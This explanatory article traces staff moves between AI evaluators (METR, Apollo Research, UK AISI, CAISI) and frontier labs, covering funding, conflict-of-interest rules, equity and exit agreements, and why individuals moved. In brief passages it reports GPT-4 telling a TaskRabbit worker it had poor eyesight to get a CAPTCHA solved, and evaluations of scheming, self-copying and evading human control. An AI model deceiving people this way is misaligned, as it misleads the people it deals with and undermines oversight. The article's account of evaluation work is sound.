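# Staff Moves Between AI Evaluation Organizations and Frontier AI Labs

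## The organizations and what counts as a move

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators are organizations outside the labs that test those models or review the labs' safety work. The main ones are two private groups, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since 2021, some people have left labs to found evaluators or join government institutes, and others have left evaluators for labs.

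Staff moves between evaluators and labs attract attention because an evaluator has to know a lab's work closely and still judge it as an outsider. Someone who has trained models at a lab has a good idea of where a safety test will miss something, but may also have friends there, own shares in the company, or hope to go back. A job change is not evidence of misconduct for these reasons, but they do make the timing, seniority and direction of the moves worth knowing. Those details are surprisingly hard to establish for organizations this small.

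### The four evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization under its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its staff measure what AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, can do on their own and, more recently, study whether agents act in ways nobody intended and whether a developer would catch them. Donations pay for the work, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. METR gets access to models by agreement with each company. For a risk report published in May 2026, its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also saw nonpublic information, such as how the companies use those models in-house, according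 to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR had 35 people in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article about METR's founder, Beth Barnes.

Apollo Research, which announced itself in 2023, mainly looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and has since run evaluations for all the major labs. Its access can include pre-release checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model from before its launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison with such checkpoints for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The labs pay for evaluations, and investors and philanthropists fund other parts of the work. A new San Francisco office had three people in May 2026, and the company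 wanted ten or more there by the end of the year. Most of the hiring is for London and San Francisco. The company now puts basic research on how scheming arises ahead of evaluating current models, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

Unlike Apollo, METR takes no money from AI labs. Foundations, pooled philanthropic funds, individual donors and UK AISI support it, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR argues that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its rule has tightened over time. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post, Barnes was open to gifts from individual lab employees within limits, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR does accept free use of the labs'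 models for formal evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

Apollo charges the labs for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes older, established industries as its model and argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price that never depends on the result. In January 2026 Apollo left the nonprofit that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a stated public purpose. It made the change because it expected demand for its research and evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). A funding round led by the investment firm 50Y paid for a new product arm, which builds software for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy still supports the company's governance and some of its research. Apollo also reserved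 two board seats, one of them for when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the first seat.

Both arrangements leave the evaluator dependent on the labs. A lab can let Apollo's contract lapse or end METR's free access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. If a lab ended the arrangement, Apollo would lose income as well as access, while METR would lose only access. This difference also affects hiring, because METR has to find donors willing to fund wages close to those at the labs, while Apollo can recover part of its wage bill from the labs.

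UK AISI is much larger than METR, with £66 million of public money a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release to see, among other things, how much they help with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they could copy themselves or evade human control. Labs give the institute early access to models, and the AI Security Institute's *About* page also mentions privileged access to the companies' development approaches, which is more than a tester gets from a finished model alone. The institute also gives grants, totaling over £15 million, and METR's list of supporters shows that one evaluator can fund another.

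The American institute started as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025, a change that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed as a continuation of the same core mission. By the end of September 2026, its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The institute did most of its work with the labs under the name CAISI, which is still the familiar one.

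CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its official remit, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assessing foreign models. Labs take part voluntarily. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the full extent of what a model can do.

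The center's budget is small for such a long list of duties. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put its operating budget at $15 million in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST gives no headcount, but its *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams and showed none of them hiring on 30 September 2026.

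### One pool of specialists

All four evaluators need people who can build tests for large models, attack their safeguards and interpret the results skeptically, and the labs want the same people. According to Barnes, the jobs overlap because part of METR's task is to check the arguments that labs make for the safety of their models, and those arguments increasingly depend on fine details of training and of the protective measures around a model. A reviewer who has fallen behind the labs' own safety research cannot tell a sound argument from a weak one. METR therefore hires people who might otherwise work at a lab, and it offers base salaries competitive with those of the top labs, according to its *Careers* page.

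Geography makes it easier to move between evaluators and labs. METR is across the bay from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Apollo opened an office in San Francisco in 2026, and CAISI has one downtown. Gyges quotes a disclosure by METR that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges sees this as a reason to doubt METR's independence. It also means that someone can move between an evaluator and a lab while keeping the same friends and staying in the same city, perhaps even in the same building.

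Evaluation organizations and labs hire from the same small pool of people. In an undated post, Barnes attributed METR's slow growth partly to the difficulty of raising enough money while pay at the labs was rising so fast. By August 2026 the complaint had changed, and Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find the people. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that the same shortage hinders proposals for independent auditors of AI companies, and noted that training new people may take longer than many expect.

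Evaluation organizations and labs hire from pools that only partly overlap. UK AISI recruits policy and operations staff from the prime minister's office and the national security community. CAISI employs only US citizens, which narrows its pool of candidates, and it needs chemists and biologists as well as programmers. METR's recent hires include new PhD graduates and contractors who became permanent staff. Competition with the labs is strongest for machine-learning researchers and engineers, so they probably account for most of the moves.

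### Kinds of move

In a direct move, a person leaves one side and takes their next main job on the other. For example, an engineer who resigns from OpenAI in March and starts at UK AISI in June has made a direct move despite the gap, because they had no other employer in between.

An indirect move includes at least one other job between the evaluation organization and the lab. For example, a METR researcher might leave for a university post, teach for two years and then join Google DeepMind. The researcher has still moved from an evaluator to a lab, but the time at the university influenced the decision to join DeepMind at least as much as the time at METR did. The longer the interval, the less such a case reveals about whether labs recruit from evaluators.

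Leaving a lab to found an evaluator should be treated separately from leaving to join an existing one. A safety scientist might quit Anthropic and, six months later, set up a nonprofit to test whether models can help people make bioweapons. The scientist has moved from a lab to an evaluator, but no evaluator recruited them. Founding an evaluator also creates new jobs, which former colleagues from the lab may fill.

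Some people work with both a lab and an evaluator without leaving either. A researcher who works four days a week at a lab and spends the fifth as a paid adviser to an evaluator has a dual role, with positions at both organizations at once. An embedded evaluator has only one employer. An example would be an Apollo Research employee who works inside a lab for three months, with a company laptop and much the same access as lab staff, while Apollo pays their salary. Apollo treats access equivalent to an employee's as the defining feature of the job. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic took in six METR employees under such an arrangement in October 2026.

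Three kinds of cases do not count as moves between evaluation organizations and labs. Someone who joined the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and works at the AI Security Institute in 2026 has the same employer, which changed its name. A researcher who goes from Apollo to METR has changed employers, but both are evaluation organizations. Unpaid advisory posts and board seats are ties rather than main jobs, and including them would change the count.

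### Evidence for a move

A claim that someone moved has two parts: the person worked at one organization until about a certain date, and at another from about a later date. Each part needs its own dated evidence, which may come from a different kind of source.

The best evidence of a move is a dated statement by the person or an employer. METR's April 2024 post on its leadership change is a good example, although the change was internal. It gives the names, old and new roles, and date. Emma Abele went from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Such statements are weaker evidence of motive, since people rarely make public all their reasons for leaving a job.

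A dated staff page ranks next. It shows who held a post on a given day, and comparing two copies from different months narrows down when someone arrived or left. In November 2026, for example, METR's page listed 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff. A staff page doesn't show where people went after they left, and it may be out of date.

Author affiliations on successive papers can fill that gap. If a researcher lists Apollo on a paper in the spring and a lab on another in the winter, they probably moved between those dates. This dating is approximate because papers take months to appear and authors often list the employer they did the work for rather than their current one.

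News reports vary in reliability. An interview in which the person confirms the new job is as good as a statement, but much coverage repeats other reports. For example, METR's headcount of 35 appeared in three publications. A Business Insider reporter visited the Berkeley office, the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the article, and 金融界 carried the summary. All three reports rest on the same visit, so counting outlets would make the figure seem far better supported than it is.

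Profiles on networking sites and forums come last. The owner writes the entry, can change it without leaving a trace, and may forget it for a year. On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, Heimersheim appears as an interpretability researcher at FAR.AI, "previously Apollo Research", with no date for either job. That is enough to establish that Stefan Heimersheim left Apollo and not enough to establish when. (FAR.AI is a research nonprofit rather than a frontier lab, so the change would not count as a move between the two sides in any case.)

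### Gaps in the public record

How well a move is publicly documented depends heavily on the person's rank. Evaluators publish a post when they change directors, and government institutes advertise it when they recruit a well-known researcher from a lab. UK AISI's description of itself, for example, names OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the places where its technical leaders previously worked. When a junior engineer leaves, the organization just removes their name from a web page. Someone who joins and leaves between two saved copies of that page doesn't appear in either.

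How visible a departure is also depends on the employer. METR and Apollo list staff by name, so a reader who keeps checking can spot a departure. UK AISI's public profile gives only the total number of technical staff, and CAISI's careers page describes teams without naming their members. A tally from public sources will therefore catch a larger share of exits from METR and Apollo than from UK AISI and CAISI, whatever the true rates are.

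METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for lab relationships, funding and other matters. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames for it. So even when a METR researcher's move to a lab is public, outsiders often cannot tell whether that person had been testing the lab's models, the detail most relevant to a possible conflict of interest.

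These gaps in the public record probably exaggerate the flow from labs to evaluators relative to the reverse flow, and make the people who move look more senior than they usually are. A government institute gains standing when it announces that a senior figure from OpenAI has joined, but a lab with thousands of employees has little reason to announce that it has hired one more engineer, even if losing that engineer was serious for a nonprofit of 35 people.

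## Founders who came from the labs, 2021 to 2023

METR exists because two people left OpenAI. The first, Paul Christiano, ran the company's language model alignment team and had helped develop the now standard method of training a model on people's preferences between its answers. He left at the end of January 2021 and in April announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research on how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. ARC did not test anyone's models that year, so it is only in hindsight that Christiano counts as a lab employee who founded an evaluator. In 2024 he took a post at the US AI Safety Institute.

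Beth Barnes built ARC's testing team. She and Christiano had worked together at OpenAI on debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Accounts differ on whether she left OpenAI in 2021 or 2022. OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, listed her as an author in July 2021, and by September 2022 she was advertising jobs on ARC's evaluations project, so she probably left between those dates. In September 2021 she made a binding pledge to give away most of her OpenAI shares, which would fit an exit that autumn, but a current employee could also have made it.

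The METR team was working inside ARC in 2022 and became a separate organization in December 2023. For a record of staff moves, 2022 is the more useful founding date because the team was already hiring and testing models before it got its own name.

An undated recruitment page, ARC Evals' *General Expression of Interest*, outlines the original plan. The new team would build tests of what advanced models could do, and later tests of whether their aims were safe. Labs could then commit that, once tests showed a model had reached a certain level of capability, they would not train a larger one until they had met a matching safety standard. The plan depended on labs being willing to listen. On another undated page, METR told applicants that its connections to labs, governments and universities were good enough for those institutions to use its findings quickly. The group was small and had no legal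 power, so these connections were probably its only way to gain access to the labs.

The plan stayed the same after the name change. In episode 34 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Barnes described METR's work as determining which dangers are worth testing for, running the evaluations, and recommending what a lab or government should do about a given result.

### Testing GPT-4

The team's first well-known evaluation was of GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, where the team's leaders had previously worked. OpenAI gave ARC early access to the model and included the findings in the safety report it published with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Barnes's team tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down, and found that the versions they tried could not do this reliably. In an episode that became famous, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle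 that websites use to keep out bots, and told a worker on the site TaskRabbit that it was a person with poor eyesight.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the tests most likely took place between then and the following March. Christiano had left OpenAI 18 to 26 months before the tests, and Barnes at most 20 months before. Testing could have begun about a year after Barnes left if she left in autumn 2021, or possibly only weeks after if she left in the summer of 2022.

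The two people in charge of ARC's evaluation had recently been colleagues of the people whose work they were assessing. This probably helps to explain how so young a team got access to an unreleased model. It also gave readers in 2023 reason to ask whether the team had gone easy on OpenAI. Little in the result supports that suspicion. OpenAI's report acknowledged that ARC had not seen the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task), which might have brought out more ability. Those limits are serious, but they came from the access OpenAI granted, and an evaluator with no past at the company would have faced them too.

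### What Barnes carried out of OpenAI

A former employee's ties to a lab include more than friendships. Barnes described hers in unusual detail in forum comments she wrote after the public learned in 2024 what OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign.

She sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and would have done so earlier if the company had allowed sales more than occasionally. OpenAI also refused to let her donate the shares, move them into a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for later gifts to charity) or give them to another employee. In September 2021, she pledged to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

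Barnes said only that the sale happened "last year". OpenAI began releasing former staff from their agreements in May 2024, and she described her own release as recent, so the sale probably took place in 2023. She therefore probably still owned OpenAI shares when her team began to test GPT-4, and may have owned them when the results came out. Her pledge to give 80% of the holding to charity reduced her personal stake to a fifth of its value, but she still had some interest in the price, since a donor may want the gift to be large. She was trying to get rid of the shares, however, and OpenAI was largely responsible for the delay.

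The second tie was a contract Barnes signed on leaving, which she calls a secret general release. In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. Hers also had a non-disparagement clause, which bars the signer from criticizing the company, and a non-solicitation clause. Non-solicitation clauses usually bar former employees from recruiting old colleagues, which would have been awkward for Barnes because she was about to hire researchers in the same city.

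At the time, Barnes did not think the clause could cover true or reasonable criticism, because that seemed absurd to her. Based on later legal advice, she understands that the whole agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. OpenAI later emailed her that it would release her from both clauses, though not from the agreement as a whole. There was still some doubt about whether the email released her, because under the agreement's terms only a document signed by both sides can change it.

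Daniel Kokotajlo, now on Apollo's board, refused to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, believing that this would cost him his shares. Barnes, who did sign, says it never occurred to her that the company could take back her shares, and she does not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. The agreement probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping to whatever she had signed, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Evaluators depend on that trust, which gives them a reason to keep even promises that no court would enforce.

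### What held back criticism

Barnes thinks several things do more than the non-disparagement clause to stop people from criticizing labs. She names confidentiality agreements first. These already cover anything a person saw inside a company, so a ban on disparagement affects only criticism based on public facts. She then cites the labs' informal powers. A company can lose interest in joint research with a critic, enforce its secrecy rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their friends on its staff, or spread false stories about their conduct. Finally, she says many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

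Her account may be unreliable because she was describing her own motives and playing down an agreement to which she was a party. But it includes admissions against her own interest, including that she and many others have felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a small circle of people they trusted. She did criticize labs publicly on some points. In another comment, she rejected the idea that Anthropic was eager for outside testing and only lacked capable testers. She wrote that METR was short of staff, but that the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that Anthropic was among the companies that could do better.

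Only part of Barnes's list comes from having worked at a lab. A founder who never worked at OpenAI has no confidentiality duties to it from a past job, but still needs its goodwill and takes on new confidentiality duties with each evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how restrictive those duties can be. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and tell readers where a finding relied on removed evidence. Barnes had no such arrangement for what she learned as an OpenAI employee.

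In the forum discussion of OpenAI's agreements, participants focused more on outsiders not having known about them than on her reasons. People had signed, moved into policy and testing jobs where others relied on their judgment of OpenAI, and told nobody about the clause. Some participants considered this a breach of trust in itself. A former employee who had been under the same kind of agreement thought that went too far. He argued that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued anyone, and that some signers may have forgotten or never noticed the clause. He still found it worrying that such a situation could arise without anyone noticing.

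The two camps' real disagreement was about proof. One side would not speak of a breach without a concrete case in which someone in a position of trust said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have kept quiet about something bad because of the clause. The other side replied that such evidence would almost never surface, because outsiders can't tell a person who has been silenced from one who has no complaints. That reply is hard to answer, and it is a good argument for disclosure at the start. If Barnes's agreement and shareholding had been disclosed alongside the GPT-4 results, readers could have judged how much they mattered. One participant proposed something similar, that anyone taking up an independent leadership post should publicly state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations, and that there should be a consistent policy on selling shares.

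Barnes wants labs to drop non-disparagement terms and to protect employees who report safety concerns, even if their reports include confidential information. She also likes the idea of marking certain company statements so that staff can anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display. Her example of such a statement is a lab's promise to pause development at some level of capability until it has safeguards in place. Employees could then correct the company's statements without first leaving to join an evaluator.

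### Apollo's founders

Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder and its chief executive, came from a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Tübingen. Lee Sharkey, another founder, came from Conjecture, a London AI safety startup that was never a frontier lab. Neither had OpenAI shares or an exit agreement when Apollo started.

Apollo Research's early senior hires are harder to trace. Its staff page gives names and titles but not previous employers, and it now lists only Hobbhahn as a co-founder. Some of the first recruits may therefore have worked at a frontier lab. Kokotajlo, who had certainly worked at one, joined in 2026, and only as a director.

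The comparison with ARC gives some idea of how much a background at OpenAI helped. ARC's evaluations project was still new in September 2022, and its results on an unreleased OpenAI model came out about six months later. Apollo took a longer route. In its first year, it presented at the British government's AI Safety Summit and sent policy recommendations to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI. Its results on an unreleased OpenAI model appeared in September 2024 with o1-preview, the early version of o1, about fifteen months after Apollo's launch.

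The difference is what one would expect if personal connections to the labs helped evaluators gain access in 2022. But two cases can't establish a rule, and the circumstances differed. ARC already existed when its testing project began, whereas Apollo's founders had to start a new organization. Apollo also gained access without such connections. By 2025 it was running evaluations for all the major labs, so any advantage METR's founders had from OpenAI did not last long.

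### The conflict rules today

Both organizations now publish rules on conflicts of interest, but they differ in how they handle a person who has one. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and its published rule has no exception for senior people. Apollo also turns down grants and investments from organizations it evaluates, though it accepts payment under the evaluation contracts, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

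METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and to disclosing in each report any that remain. This is more flexible than Apollo's rule because it lets METR keep a specialist with a conflict on a project when nobody else could do the work, which matters for such a small organization. However, readers then have to decide how much to discount a report when one of its contributors had a conflict.

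If Barnes still held her OpenAI shares in 2022, Apollo's present rule would have barred her from evaluating GPT-4, and a tiny team would have had to do its most important work without its founder. METR's present rule would have let her take part if the report disclosed the shares. Labs have begun to set their own conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company under evaluation among the things that make an evaluator independent. Barnes could not have met that condition in 2022 because OpenAI controlled when she could sell.

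Job talks are harder to deal with than shares, which a person either owns or does not. Neither METR's published summary of its policy nor Apollo's public rules mention staff who are negotiating for a job at a lab. One could stretch Apollo's phrase "financial interest" to cover someone with a written offer that includes shares. It fits less well for someone who has only had friendly conversations with a recruiter, though that person may have just as much reason to please the lab.

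Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the evaluators on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The assessment came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The report nevertheless gave "No" as the answer to a standard question about whether any of the evaluators also worked for the company.

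That question comes from the checklist in AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent testing published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. METR contributed to the standard. The question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the lab last month or will start there next month can truthfully answer no.

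Bak-Coleman invents an extreme case and says no specific item on the checklist would catch any of it. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He writes a favorable report and accepts the job.

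The example is a caricature, and it leaves out AEF-1's general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose any relevant conflict of interest. An honest evaluator would report the job offer under that requirement. METR seems to have done much the same in the real case, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. The system worked insofar as the public found out, but on this account METR did not keep the person off the assessment.

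Bak-Coleman's stronger criticism is the comparison with older fields. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. By that standard, Christiano and Barnes would both have had to declare their time at OpenAI when ARC's findings on GPT-4 appeared, because neither had been gone much more than two years. Two American heart associations also consider ties to competitors. A member of their guideline panels with ties to the maker of a rival drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

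A similar arrangement would suit evaluators better than a choice between full participation and none. A researcher in talks with Anthropic could keep building and running tests, where others can check the work, and leave the conclusions to colleagues who have no job offer. This would require staff to tell their employer about job talks before there is anything to sign. Many would be reluctant, because most people who talk to another employer stay where they are and would rather their boss never knew.

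## Institute leaders recruited from the labs, 2023 to 2024

The British government had to recruit AI researchers, whereas METR and Apollo could start with their founders. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair the government's new AI taskforce, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join that April. Within a year, two people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind held senior technical posts there.

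### From taskforce to institute

In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to give the government access to models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The taskforce, then a month old, would test the models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

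The new body was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for any company's decision to release a model, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). With no legal power over the labs, it had little to bargain with except the quality of its testing, so recruitment mattered more than at an ordinary government agency.

Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. He tracked recruitment by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said the total had risen from 3 years to more than 50 in eleven weeks, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and several research groups outside industry. It reached 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. The measure is crude, since one person with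 ten years of experience counts the same as ten people with a year each. It also gave Hogarth a reason to recruit from the labs, where much of the experience was.

The institute's first research leaders came from universities. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became research director in September 2023 and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research program. In October Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier led an ethics team at Twitter, joined from Humane Intelligence, a group she had co-founded to test AI for social harms. By February 2024 Krueger was back in academia, and Chowdhury had given up her role as a research director to focus on other projects. Their departures and the next arrivals, who included a team leader from DeepMind, made the institute's research leadership look more like a lab's.

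### Leung, Irving and Summerfield

Jade Leung led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. She dealt with regulation, international governance and safety protocols for OpenAI's future models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced her arrival on 30 October 2023 and recommended her doctoral thesis, which is also about AI governance. She went on to run the institute's technical side, although she had worked in policy at OpenAI rather than on its research teams.

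Jade Leung moved directly from OpenAI to the AI Security Institute in October 2023. Billy Perrigo of TIME wrote that she quit OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer, but the institute announced that title only the following May, in its *Fourth progress report* (2024). In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

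Geoffrey Irving was the better-known scientist. He had co-led a Google Brain team that taught neural networks to prove theorems, then led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on AGI safety, and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. His best-known idea is debate, the safety method that Barnes and Christiano had also worked on at OpenAI. Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that, during the taskforce's first weeks of hiring, a possible recruit doubted the government would ever get someone like Irving.

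In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote that he left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024. He spent the interval on family travel, walks around London and a mathematics project. Hogarth announced the appointment on 5 February, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) described Irving as still a DeepMind employee. He may have accepted the job in December and still been serving out his notice, or UKTN may have relied on an old profile. Either way, he took no other job in between, so this was also a direct move. He began as a research director, became chief scientist, and left in 2026 to set up a nonprofit.

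Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, became a research director in February 2024, in charge of work on AI's effects on society. His earlier role at DeepMind is unclear. Hogarth wrote that Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, but gave no job title or dates, so he may have been an employee, a paid consultant or a professor who wrote papers with its staff. According to the AI Security Institute, Summerfield still leads a laboratory at Oxford, so he is best treated as an academic recruit with a long-standing tie to DeepMind, not as a direct hire from the company.

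Leung's and Irving's moves to the institute raised the same question as Barnes and Christiano's role in testing GPT-4, which was whether evaluators would be lenient toward former colleagues. Perrigo reported in September 2024 that Leung's main duties included designing and overseeing the institute's evaluations. The institute tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that year, about a year after Leung had left the company. Readers could check ARC's findings on GPT-4 for signs of leniency, but the British institute often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trust that its evaluations are fair.

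The taskforce promised that all appointments would comply with its department's conflict-of-interest policy and, at the end of a term, with the government's business appointment rules. Those rules can require departing officials to seek permission or wait before taking certain outside jobs, but they do not cover ties to a recent employer. The conflict-of-interest policy could cover such ties, but Hogarth did not mention in his announcements about Leung and Irving whether they held shares in their old companies or would take no part in testing those companies' models.

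### Why Irving left a lab

Irving has explained his decision several times, most fully in *Why I joined AISI*, a post for the institute's website. He began by saying that safety research was too slow for the rate at which AI was advancing. Every existing technical approach, he wrote, still had to pass important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had made little progress on problems they had known about for years.

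He expected many of the approaches to work, given enough time, and thought governments could help provide that time. If officials understood the risks and the gaps in the defenses, they could coordinate a more cautious course among companies that would otherwise race. Most people at the labs mean well, he wrote, but the market constantly pushes them to put speed first. He also told Perrigo that even labs that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure cannot easily do so.

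He also argued that all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He therefore expected to have much more influence at the institute than on a lab's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He wanted a larger share of safety researchers to follow him, though not all of them.

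Irving's remaining reason was personal. Safety work inside a lab makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the benefit outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found that argument uncomfortable to live with day to day. It was a relief to do work he felt sure was good overall. This probably explains his departure from DeepMind better than the arguments about government do. Someone who believed only that policy work was short of people could have stayed at a lab and advised ministers on the side, and a higher salary would not have removed the discomfort.

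Both the post and the 2026 essay invite readers to apply for jobs, so some of the enthusiasm is salesmanship. The essay is still more persuasive than the post, because in it Irving retracts a belief he held when he moved. When he left DeepMind, he assumed he was setting technical safety research aside, since most of the work he wanted to see done seemed to fit better inside a company with large computers and deep access to its own models. He now considers that a mistake. Some projects do need a lab, such as those that require full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or complete access to the inner workings of the best models. But lab staff easily come to see those projects as the ones that matter. That habit, along with a shared culture and some groupthink, keeps the companies' safety research within a narrow range of strategies.

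If Irving is right, it matters where safety researchers work even when nobody's judgment is compromised. A researcher who leaves a lab for an evaluator may work on problems the lab would have neglected.

### Pay, access and freedom

The government openly acknowledged that it could not match lab salaries. In an October 2023 report, Hogarth wrote that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and that it could compete on "mission". Leung took a big pay cut. By May 2026, staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, and many had given up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Lab pay rose steeply between 2023 and 2026, so the 2023 recruits may have given up less, at least in salary.

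The taskforce wanted its researchers to have the same resources for safety work they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It helped launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The companies had also promised it early access to models, but nobody had settled what early access meant.

TIME later reported that the government first asked the labs for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let its researchers study the model from the inside. The labs refused. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They still worried that lab employees would watch the tests and adjust the models to pass them. Under the compromise, the labs would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves,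 while the testers would keep classified information out of their questions. Irving said testers could work around that last restriction by asking for help with a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

Irving had less access to AI models at the institute than at DeepMind. He acknowledged in early 2025 that, with that level of access, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behavior could be done only at the labs. But he gained access to people in government. Within days of starting, he was advising on the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that 16 AI companies made at a summit in May 2024, and he attended the summit with the British delegation.

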